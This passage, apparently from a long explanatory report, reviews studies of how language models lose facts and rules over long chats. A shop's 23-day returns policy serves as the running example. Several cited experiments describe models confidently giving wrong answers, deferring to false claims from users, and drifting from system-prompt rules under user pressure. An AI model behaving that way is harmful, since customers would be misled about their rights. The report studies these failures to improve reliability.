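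The experiment used eight versions of the planted sentence, some close to the question's wording and others only loosely related to it. In short texts, the stronger models found even the loosely related ones, but accuracy on those fell faster as the text grew. For the shop, "What is the returns period?" closely matches a page headed "Returns period", but a customer at the end of a long chat is more likely to write something like "Is it too late to send the lamp back?" A test that only uses the page's own wording could miss drift that customers would run into.

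Sentences that resembled the answer also lowered accuracy. Chroma added sentences about a tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, advice from a classmate in high school, and a tip the writer no longer believed in. Adding one of these reduced accuracy, adding four reduced it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Some of these sentences lowered accuracy more than others.

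This seems to conflict with the finding that codes for other things made almost no difference. The results probably differ because the codes were easier to tell apart. A question about the river's code contains the one word that separates it from the other codes, but telling the classmate's current advice from advice the writer has since abandoned requires reading the whole sentence. By that reasoning, the dishwasher maker's 14-day limit for reporting a fault should be fairly harmless, whereas a line on the shop's own site allowing 14 days for exchanges could lead to wrong answers.

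When they failed, Claude models more often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both replies lower the follow rate, but they affect the customer differently. An assistant that admits it can't find the returns period sends the customer to a human, while one that says "14 days" tells the customer they have nine fewer days than the policy allows.

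All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in a logical order. Chroma gives no explanation in its report. Customers write in a logical order, so experiments padded with random words may underestimate how much real chat degrades performance.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once with an extract of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did much better with the extract. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both. The full histories contained some look-alikes as well as filler, and many questions required the model to combine facts from several places, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. The answers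 also came from the user's own remarks, whereas a support assistant should take a returns policy from the official source.

### One fact or several

The number of facts a question needs seems to matter a good deal. In a controlled study, *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the model must combine information from several. For each question, they kept a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and put unrelated passages from the same question set in front of it until the text reached 2,048 tokens. They excluded any unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer.

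| Model and questions in Dhara and Sheth's study | Correct at 256 tokens | Correct at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, single passage | 63.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, single passage | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1, several passages | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, several passages | 50.5% | 26.0% |

According to the abstract, the loss on HotpotQA is nearly twice the loss on SQuAD, but in the study's figures it is at least four times as large. The smallest loss, 2.5 points, represents only five questions out of 200.

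On this evidence, a long chat is more likely to cause errors when a question needs several facts than when it needs one. A customer who asks how long the returns period is needs one fact, but the answer to whether they can still return a sale item that arrived late may depend on the returns period, the sale rules and the delivery date. Those could be spread across the system prompt, a lookup and an earlier message.

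The study has two weaknesses as a guide to support chats. Its longest text, 2,048 tokens, is only about as long as the shop's system prompt alone. Its 256-token passages were chosen because they contain the answer, but they may leave out other facts that a HotpotQA question needs, which could explain part of the low scores at every length.

### A conversation of 200 turns

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (December 2025), Ma and Liu reported an experiment much more like a chat. They gave the assistant 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Each later message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, including encyclopedia extracts, stories, maths problems and sometimes false statements about the facts. At each turn, the assistant had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended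 on the 12 facts.

The assistants didn't forget, although the researchers had expected them to. GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200 turns. In response to an attempt to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original instruction and asked for clarification.

Ma and Liu state that the whole conversation fitted within the models' context windows. Their figures don't quite support this. They reckon with about 500 tokens per turn, or 100,000 tokens over 200 turns. But 500 tokens is about 375 words, which is less than the shortest message they describe. At 400 to 800 words per message, the users' side alone comes to:

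- 76,000 to 151,000 tokens for GPT-4o's 142 turns
- 107,000 to 213,000 tokens for DeepSeek's 200 turns

GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens, so its conversation would have fitted if the messages were of average length and the replies were short. The researchers only assumed that DeepSeek's window was long enough. At the average message length, the users' text in its conversation would have reached about 160,000 tokens.

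If the opening messages did drop out, the assistants could still have answered correctly, because they kept repeating the facts. GPT-4o often restated them word for word in its summaries, which put a copy near the end of the text at almost every turn. The 23-day example is different, because nobody mentions the returns period before the customer asks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lot of unrelated text doesn't make a model lose facts it is using all the time, but weaker evidence about a policy that comes up once, late in the chat.

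### Long-input scores in late 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and developers report much better results for their successors. The most recent scores below are from September 2026 and predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model on 3 September 2026, includes results on the MRCR test. The model reads a very long conversation containing several similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third of eight. The Claude scores come from two other tests. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace paths from one point in a large network of connected points. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild software from the finished program and its documentation.

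| Model | Test | Length in tokens | Score | Date reported |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight similar requests | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0% | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight similar requests | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight similar requests | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, path tracing | 256,000 | 91.1 | 9 June 2026 |
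| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, path tracing | 1 million | 79.4 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | ProgramBench | up to 1 million | 87.6% | 1 September 2026 |

The ProgramBench score is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, where it is the only result under the long-context heading. The GraphWalks scores are from Anthropic's June card, as reported by Agentpedia, a website for developers.

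Only MRCR comes close to testing look-alike text in a conversation, and GPT-6 Astra made no errors on it at 35 times the length of the shop's chat. The Claude tests contain little or no filler. Chroma points out that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a larger network to search, so the task gets harder as it gets longer.

A support assistant may perform worse than its model's published scores. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, and a shop that wants quick replies may choose a lower setting. At GPT-6 Astra's standard rate of $10 per million input tokens, each reply at the end of the shop's 14,000-token chat would cost about 14 cents before any discount for reused text. Many companies will choose a smaller, cheaper model, so the experiments on small models remain relevant to them.

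### Finding a sentence and choosing an authority

A model could score 100 per cent on all of these tests and still tell the customer "30 days".

In a planted-sentence test, usually only one sentence in the text answers the question, and the model has to find and repeat it. MRCR is harder because there are eight candidate replies, but the question states the rule for choosing between them, so the right one can be identified by counting the requests.

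The customer who asks "So how long have I got?" gives no such rule. By the sixty-first message, the context might contain the 23 days on the shop's returns page, the dishwasher maker's 14 days and the customer's own remark that the shop had always given 30. A perfect search would find all three. To choose the 23 days, the model has to give more weight to the company's designation of the returns page as authoritative than to how recent a statement is or how well it matches the question. The customer's remark may be the closest match, since the same person wrote the remark and the question.

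Planted sentences also tend to state facts that nobody could know in advance, such as a river's secret code. A model that fails to find the code has no plausible substitute, whereas a model that overlooks the returns policy can answer with the familiar 30 days. In the RAG-Stress experiment, models often failed to adopt the document's answer even without a long conversation to search through.

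## Whether written rules lose their hold as a conversation grows

In the RAG-Stress experiment, systems followed their documents more often when told that the documents took priority over their own knowledge. A shop relies on the same kind of instruction when its system prompt tells the assistant to take policy answers from the returns page. The instruction appears once, at the top of the context. If it has less effect after sixty exchanges, the assistant could answer "30 days" even with the 23-day policy in its context.

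None of the experiments below used a returns policy. Most of them measured whether models kept to rules about style, format or role-play.

### What counts as drift

A wrong answer late in a chat can have causes other than drift, which is a change over the course of one conversation.

If the shop runs its short test chats in March and its long ones in April, the provider may update the model in between. The new version could lower the follow rate in the long chats, even though it would have lowered the rate in short chats too. A fair comparison uses the same version for both.

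Answers also vary from run to run, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) separated this variation from drift with two experiments in which five models played a student with a specified level of ADHD symptoms. In one, the researchers compared the results of 4,962 fresh starts. In the other, they tracked changes over nine turns in each of 3,952 conversations. A shop needs both comparisons too. If its assistant answers "23 days" in 90 of 100 short chats and 88 of 100 long ones, the difference could easily be chance.

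Finally, the assistant may have been wrong from the start. Ma and Liu, whose assistants kept track of 12 facts through a very long chat, also asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay in a single request. It wrote only 326 words, which can't be drift because there was no earlier conversation.

### Obeying a rule and stating it

A model can state a rule correctly while breaking it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), seven models drafted research plans from briefs with five to eight fixed constraints each. Over six turns, a simulated user pushed for changes such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the restatement could not influence the next draft.

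The last restatements were 97.3 per cent accurate on average, but human raters found at least one broken constraint in 36.6 per cent of the plans they read from these conversations, compared with 7.7 per cent of plans written in a single turn. Over the same number of turns, the models kept to the constraints better when the user only said "Continue." than when the user pushed for changes. The pressure therefore weakened compliance more than the number of turns did, and a customer chatting about a dishwasher doesn't apply that kind of pressure.

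The models role-playing students showed a similar split. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave them a symptom questionnaire during the conversation, their answers stayed stable, but in open conversation the symptoms became less visible in what the "student" said. This decline almost disappeared when the other speaker kept returning to relevant situations, such as lectures and homework.

Smaller models may fail both to follow their rules and to state them. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 88.7 per cent of its current rules at the first turn and 65.3 per cent at the eighth. When told to write out its current rules before each answer, it produced a correct list only 0.3 per cent of the time. This was a harder test than quoting a fixed policy, because the user kept changing and withdrawing rules.

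A customer who asks "How long do I have to return this?" wants the assistant to state a rule. Most of the declines below are in how well assistants obey rules, so they probably overstate the risk for a plain policy question. But the assistant must also obey the instruction to take policy answers from the returns page, and nobody reminds it of that instruction when the customer asks. It could recite the instruction on request and still answer from general knowledge.

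### The attention-dilution argument

The usual explanation for drift concerns attention and has four steps:

1. For each new token, every attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens already in the context.
2. Each new message adds tokens that take some of that total.
3. The rule stays the same length, so its share falls.
4. Below some share, the rule no longer governs the reply.

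If a head spread its attention evenly, the rule's share would be simple to calculate:

share = tokens in the rule ÷ all tokens in the context

The shop's 2,000-token system prompt would receive nearly all of the model's attention at the customer's first message and about 14 per cent after sixty exchanges, when the context reaches 14,000 tokens.

The first step is true by construction. The others depend on how trained models distribute their attention and how much attention a model must give a rule to follow it.

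The argument that written rules lose their hold as a conversation grows became prominent with Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, some about language or format, such as "Always reply in French", and some about remembering facts. They then had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one chatbot at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a standard question and scored the reply with a short program.

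Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it had never seen. Drift also occurred when the other chatbot had no system prompt. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that the system prompt received in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. This share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly with each new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues concluded that text from the other speaker dilutes attention to the system prompt in a way the model's own text doesn't. They acknowledged that their measurement shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

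For stronger evidence, the researchers increased the prompt's share of attention using a method called split-softmax. It replaces the share, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 14 per cent would become 37 per cent. The chatbot followed its prompt better, but its score on a general knowledge test fell as the intervention grew stronger. This shows that attention to the prompt affects how well the chatbot follows it, but extra attention might help even if the drift had another cause.

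Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the third step more directly. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same passage of Wikipedia text, and measured how far apart the models' internal states remained. Since the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, it shrank roughly as

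difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Each doubling of the text therefore left 62 to 68 per cent of the difference. Boosting attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution stopped the fading or reversed it.

So a prompt's influence fades while the model processes other text. But the models were very small by current standards, the longest passages ran to about 2,000 tokens, and nobody asked the models about the prompt afterwards. Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are misleading, because models give a lot of attention to some tokens that carry little information. In a further test on conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text helped no more than a constant one. If dilution were the whole problem, the growing boost should have helped more.

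The fourth step has the least support. None of these experiments identifies a share below which a rule stops working, and some later work simply assumes the step. *StateGate* (2026) includes a proof that obedience to rules in ordinary language decays in long contexts, but the proof assumes that the chance of an effective response falls to zero as the context grows.

### Recency, content and the customer's question

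Evenly spread attention also does not explain what happens when a user changes a rule late in a chat. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which users asked everyday questions and gave the assistant rules about style or format. With one rule set at the start, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26 per cent between the first turn and the last. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12 per cent.

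In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. At turn 41, with forty turns already in the context, the models obeyed the new rule about as well as they had obeyed the original at turn 1. If the models spread attention evenly across the text, they should have obeyed the new rule poorly, because it would have received the same small share as an old rule of the same length. Canaverde and colleagues also found that obedience declined faster after a late replacement. An even spread would predict a slower decline, because a few more turns hardly change the proportions of a long text. Replies written under the old rule might have led the models to return to it, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

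Models still followed a fresh instruction after a long chat, which is good news for a shop. The decline under a single opening rule is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only the most recent part of any conversation that exceeded a model's context window. For some models, the rule may have been cut from the conversation.

The content of a rule also affects whether models follow it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instructions 26 per cent of the time when the instructions appeared in a tool's description and 65 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated them. But an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did.

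Long conversations may weaken policy answers less than they weaken style rules, because attention favours text that matches what the model is looking for. A question about returning a lamp matches the returns page, which should raise the page's share of attention when the model needs it. Nothing in a message about a neighbour's dog matches "never use bullet points", so the message doesn't draw attention to that rule. The role-playing students fit this idea, since relevant questions brought their symptoms back. The customer's question should draw less attention to the instruction that gives the page its authority, because the question doesn't mention authority.

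Newer models still drift on tasks where nothing prompts them to. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) repeated the student role-play over 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Even restating the whole role description during the conversation only reduced the drift.

### Drift that levels off

Attention dilution suggests that a rule keeps losing influence as a chat grows. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* that drift instead rises to a certain level and then fluctuates around it.

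The researchers compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for staying on task. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between each open model and GPT-4.1, which grows as their probabilities for the next token move apart. In one task, a user asked for exactly three formal bullet points and then, over eight turns, made conflicting requests such as "add personal anecdotes". The other task used τ-bench, a customer service test in which one model plays the customer and another the support agent.

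The divergence moved up and down but did not keep growing. To estimate where it settled, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the turn-by-turn changes:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn and a low one tends to rise. The expected change is zero at the settling level, −a ÷ b, which was 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B in the customer service test.

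Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards its task, but random variation could be a simpler explanation. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, a high value would still tend to precede a lower one, and the correlation between the current value and the next change would be about −0.7. The correlations they report are only somewhat stronger than that, so they are weak evidence for a restoring force. The finding that divergence stayed within a range doesn't depend on whether such a force exists.

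That range is weak evidence about a support assistant. In the customer service test, the researchers measured the model playing the customer, not the one answering. A model could also diverge from GPT-4.1 by a stable amount while giving wrong answers at a stable rate. And eight turns may be too few to reveal a slow decline, because obedience to a single rule kept falling over the 50 turns of SEQUOR. Kruthof found that the models' adherence to their constraints stopped falling after the second turn, but their plans kept getting more complicated.

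The shape of the decline affects which exchanges a shop should test. If its assistant's follow rate fell from 95 to 85 per cent in the first ten exchanges and then stayed there, tests at the tenth and sixtieth exchanges would show no difference, and the team might conclude that nothing had drifted. To detect the drop, it would also need to test at the first exchange.

### Prohibitions and requirements

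*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments on individual rules. Twelve models helped investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told each model to read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The file then stayed in the conversation, like a returns page that a customer support assistant looked up once, early in the chat.

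From turn 6 on, the user mostly said to continue the investigation. Each conversation ended at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 with a request for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked that summary against all eight rules. Most combinations of model, depth and version had 30 trials.

The conversation had three versions, the first with no added text. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaced these with descriptions of monitoring tools, which were similar in length and structure but unrelated to cloud operations. Gamage reports 4,416 trials in total, which matches the figures for individual models if we exclude the 360 trials with the monitoring tools.

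Only four models have results for each rule. Without added text, they obeyed the rules in these percentages of trials at turns 5 and 25:

| Rule in Gamage's experiment | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Required:** closing audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| **Required:** "STATUS:" at the start | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
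| **Required:** incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibited:** bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibited:** headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibited:** first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibited:** code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| **Prohibited:** the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

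Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mistral fits that description best, since it included the required incident number every time even as it went back to using bullet points. But across the four models, most of the decline is in one prohibition. Compliance with the bans on "however" and the first person barely declined. Qwen often left out the required audit tag, and Nemotron got better at following the requirements as the conversation went on.

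Gemma's rule-following did not decline. It broke no rules without added text, and it broke rules in only two of its 185 trials with the cloud tools. Gamage couldn't establish why. Gemma's results show that this kind of drift isn't inevitable at 25 turns, and that a shop can't assume its own model will behave like another.

Gamage reports the share of summaries that broke at least one rule for all 12 models. Without added text, that share rose between turns 5 and 25 in seven models, fell in three and stayed the same in two. It rose from 3 to 47 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 10 to 3 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial at every depth, so its failures can't count as drift over the turns tested. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, ran under names that always point to the provider's current version, so an update during the 18 days of testing could have affected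 their results.

A requirement may last longer than a prohibition because the model can copy its own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gives it an example to follow, while the absence of bullet points is less noticeable. A reply that does contain bullet points also sets an example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from attention dilution, and no one measured attention in any of the models.

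Gamage used the monitoring-tool version to test whether extra length alone causes violations, but ran it on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the cloud tools had raised the share of summaries with a violation by about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. Adding the monitoring tools instead, though they were somewhat longer, produced 38 per cent of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Gamage attributes the rest to the content of the cloud tools, which was more closely related to the task.

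This fits the evidence that look-alike text does more harm than neutral text, but it is weak support for a general claim. With about 180 trials in each version, Llama's 7-point difference could be chance. Neither model has results for individual rules, so the check can't explain Mistral's bullet points. It also doesn't explain the decline over the conversation, because Llama's violations rose to 47 per cent at turn 25 with or without the cloud tools. Gamage also reports a regression across the models in which the number of tokens predicted violations but the number of turns didn't, which again suggests that length matters.

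After the summary, Gamage asked the model to work out how many seconds passed between two events in logs it had read earlier. This task resembles finding "23 days" on an earlier page much more than avoiding bullet points does, so it would have been the most useful measurement for a returns policy. But Gamage used the answers only as an informal check and did not score them in the main results.

### Dependent steps instead of length

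A long conversation may also contain more work. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes the decline of AI agents to the number of dependent steps in a task, where each step needs the result of the one before. If a model gets each step right with probability r, its chance of completing H steps is

success = r^H

An agent that completes each step 95 per cent of the time would complete four steps in a row 81 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 44 per cent of the time, even if the context stayed short throughout.

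Mittal tested nine models on four artificial tasks, for a total of 10,664 runs. Three tasks involved following a series of operations, such as updating account balances, tracking a variable or editing a string of characters. In the fourth, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. DeepSeek-V3 always reached the end of a four-link chain but reached the end of a sixteen-link chain only 27 per cent of the time. The formula fit the success rates better than the alternatives did in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

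To separate steps from length, Mittal presented the first three tasks in several ways and measured how quickly success fell each time the number of steps doubled. A more negative slope means a faster decline:

| Condition in Mittal's experiment | What the model received | Slope |
|---|---|---:|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
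| Padded | All operations in a single turn | −0.40 |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and putting everything in one turn did not clearly change the slope. Mittal concludes that step count drives the decline rather than context length.

Despite its name, the "padded" condition added no unrelated text. It put all the steps into one message, so it tests whether spreading work over several turns matters. Neither it nor the compressed condition tests the effect of filler. The compressed condition removed parts of the model's own earlier work, and losing relevant history can harm a model even if irrelevant history harms it too. A test of filler would keep the operations the same and insert unrelated talk between them, such as talk about a house move.

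Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and projects a 42 per cent success rate for eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2 per cent. Averaging the predictions for individual models could produce a higher figure, although the paper describes the projection as using the average r.

The distinction between steps and length is still useful for a support team. Working out whether a customer can still return a late sale item might take four steps. At 97 per cent accuracy per step, the assistant would get the answer right about 89 per cent of the time, however long the chat was. If the customer had also changed the order five times, the answer might depend on every change, and the longer chat would then be a harder task. Sixty exchanges about a dog and a dishwasher add no steps, so a fall in the follow rate after them would need another explanation.

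## Statements in the conversation that replace the policy

Sixty exchanges about a dog and a dishwasher contain no returns period. If the assistant then answers "30 days" instead of the shop's 23, it got the number from a rival source. There are four main candidates:

- The customer's belief: the customer writes, "It's 30 days, right?"
- The assistant's own earlier guess: in the fifth exchange, before any lookup, the assistant wrote, "You'll normally have 30 days to send things back."
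- An outdated document: a lookup fetched last year's returns page, and the assistant reports, "Our returns page says 14 days."
- General knowledge: nobody has mentioned a period, and the assistant answers, "Most items can go back within 30 days."

A tester can edit or delete the first three, but can only infer the effect of general knowledge from the answers.

### What the customer claims

The wording of a false claim makes a large difference to whether a model accepts it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, added false claims to 300 multiple-choice exam questions that one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, otherwise almost never got wrong. The claims varied in who made them, how confident they sounded, whether an argument followed, and where they appeared:

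| Claim in Ni's experiment | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.9% |
| Hedged, from another participant, after the question | 6.6% |
| Confident, from the session organiser, after the question | 49.9% |
| Confident, from the session organiser, with a false argument, before the question | 90.0% |

"It's 30 days, right?" is closest to the second row, because the customer is unsure, has no authority and gives no reason. "Your manager told me it's 30 days" is closer to the third row.

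An unsupported claim caused the most errors when it came just before the model's answer, with an average error rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was in the system prompt. But when the claim came with a false argument, it caused more errors before the question (67.2 per cent) than after it (40.4 per cent). A customer's unsupported remark might therefore matter most in the final message, although Ni varied the claim's position within a single short prompt, not across sixty exchanges.

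Moving a false claim from the end of the system prompt to the top of the user's message changed the error rate by only a few points. If placement matters as little for true statements, a shop can't rely on the system prompt alone to give its policy authority.

Models also differ widely in how readily they defer. Ni cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Exam questions test what a model learned in training, whereas a support assistant would weigh the customer's claim against the policy text.

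### What the assistant has already said

If the assistant guesses "30 days" in the fifth exchange, the guess stays in the context for every later reply. Ni tested how much an earlier answer matters by showing the model its own first answer and reasoning, followed by someone else's claim. This test used 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time.

A bare false claim made the model abandon 27.6 per cent of its correct answers without the replay and 1.9 per cent with it. But the replay also made the model less likely to correct wrong answers. A bare correct note fixed 80.2 per cent of wrong first answers without the replay and 23.3 per cent with it. Part of that gap is unrelated to the note, since the model also corrected itself less often when it could see its first answer. After Ni allowed for this, the replay still reduced corrections from the note by 40 percentage points.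 A note that explained the correct answer fixed 71.4 per cent even with the replay.

The protection was about the same when Ni presented the replayed text as another participant's solution, so it doesn't seem to depend on the work being attributed to the model. A worked answer in the context is enough. A support assistant's casual "30 days" comes without any working, so it may be easier to change.

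*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest replay study. It started from finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. It covered 627 tasks, including maths problems, database queries and programming exercises, and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse in these conversations than when they received the whole task in one message.

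To test whether the models' own replies contributed, the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged." They then had the same model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Replacing the replies also made the conversations shorter, which could have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers took a subset of 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. Length made no clear difference, so the benefit came from removing the replies' content.

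### Small averages and decisive replies

Removing the earlier replies raised scores by only 0.027 on average because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because later requests built on code the model had already written. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149.

The same is true of individual conversations. Of the 1,924 that were scored only as right or wrong, 595 had originally failed, and 303 of those now succeeded, while 195 that had originally succeeded now failed. About a quarter of the results changed, but the net gain was only 108 conversations, or 5.6 per cent.

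Averaging can also hide a decisive reply within one conversation. Suppose the shop's assistant has written sixty replies, of which 59 are about the dog and the dishwasher and one contains the guess of 30 days. A tester removes one reply at a time and asks the returns question again. Only removing the guess changes the answer, from 30 days to 23. The average effect of a removal is then 1 in 60, under 2 percentage points, even though the guess alone determined the answer the customer received.

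Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it was given the whole task at once. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite its later replies. On average, 57.6 per cent of the replies in a conversation had no effect on the score, 31.5 per cent lowered it and 10.8 per cent raised it. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. A reply's distance from the final question had almost no bearing on its effect, so an early guess can still do harm late in a conversation.

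Some of these improvements are luck. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and a few of those would have gone better on a second attempt even without an edit. They also tried about six edits per conversation, so there were several chances for one to appear to help by chance. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

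They checked for this on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B by comparing each edit with a fresh run that kept the original reply. The average gain was 0.085, compared with 0.148 in the main analysis of single edits. Of 219 edits, 57 helped and 35 did harm. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

### Carry-over in real conversations

The tasks in that study were artificial, and each user message added something the model needed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from two public collections. In these, 36.4 per cent of users' later messages made sense on their own. When the researchers replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder, a GPT-5 judge rated the quality of the next reply only modestly lower. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as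 well as keeping the full text, or better.

They then looked for what they call "context pollution", where something in an earlier reply causes a fault in a later one. An automated classifier found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 per cent) and in 59 of 150 conversations (39.3 per cent). Most often, the model stuck to an earlier reply's approach when the user had asked for something different. In 27 cases, it repeated a false fact from an earlier reply, as a support assistant would if it repeated an incorrect "30 days" from early in the chat.

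In 96 cases covering the three most common kinds of fault, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as random Wikipedia passages. None of the faults recurred. This suggests that the faults came from the content of the replies rather than the length of the conversation, as the length-matched replacements in Li's study also suggested. However, the result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply once that fact has been removed. Some faults would probably also have disappeared if the researchers had run the model again with the original replies.

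The two studies' findings are compatible. Most earlier replies have little effect on the next one, some help, and a minority cause errors the model would otherwise have avoided. But in both studies, the earlier replies mostly competed with the user's instructions, and neither tested whether a guess can override an official text that is also in the context.

An assistant may keep relying on a guess because the customer didn't object to it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models often take a user's next message as confirmation of an assumption the user never endorsed. If the assistant wrongly says "30 days" and the customer replies, "Great. Anyway, the dog got out again," the assistant may treat the period as settled, even though the customer had no way of knowing it was wrong.

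### Users who contradict the system prompt

Developers often train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the most weight to instructions in the system prompt, followed by those in the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies, and retrieved documents. This ranking is awkward for a shop whose assistant looks up its policy, because the returns page is a retrieved document and ranks below the customer's messages. Only the instruction in the system prompt gives the page priority.

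Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measured how well models keep to the system prompt when users contradict it. Their test used formatting rules. In one example, the system prompt required two paragraphs in capital letters, and the user asked for a single paragraph in lower case. The table shows how often the models followed the rules they should have followed:

| Model in the IHDec study | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
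|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with hierarchy training | 42.1% | 36.0% | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0% | 75.1% | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 85.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |

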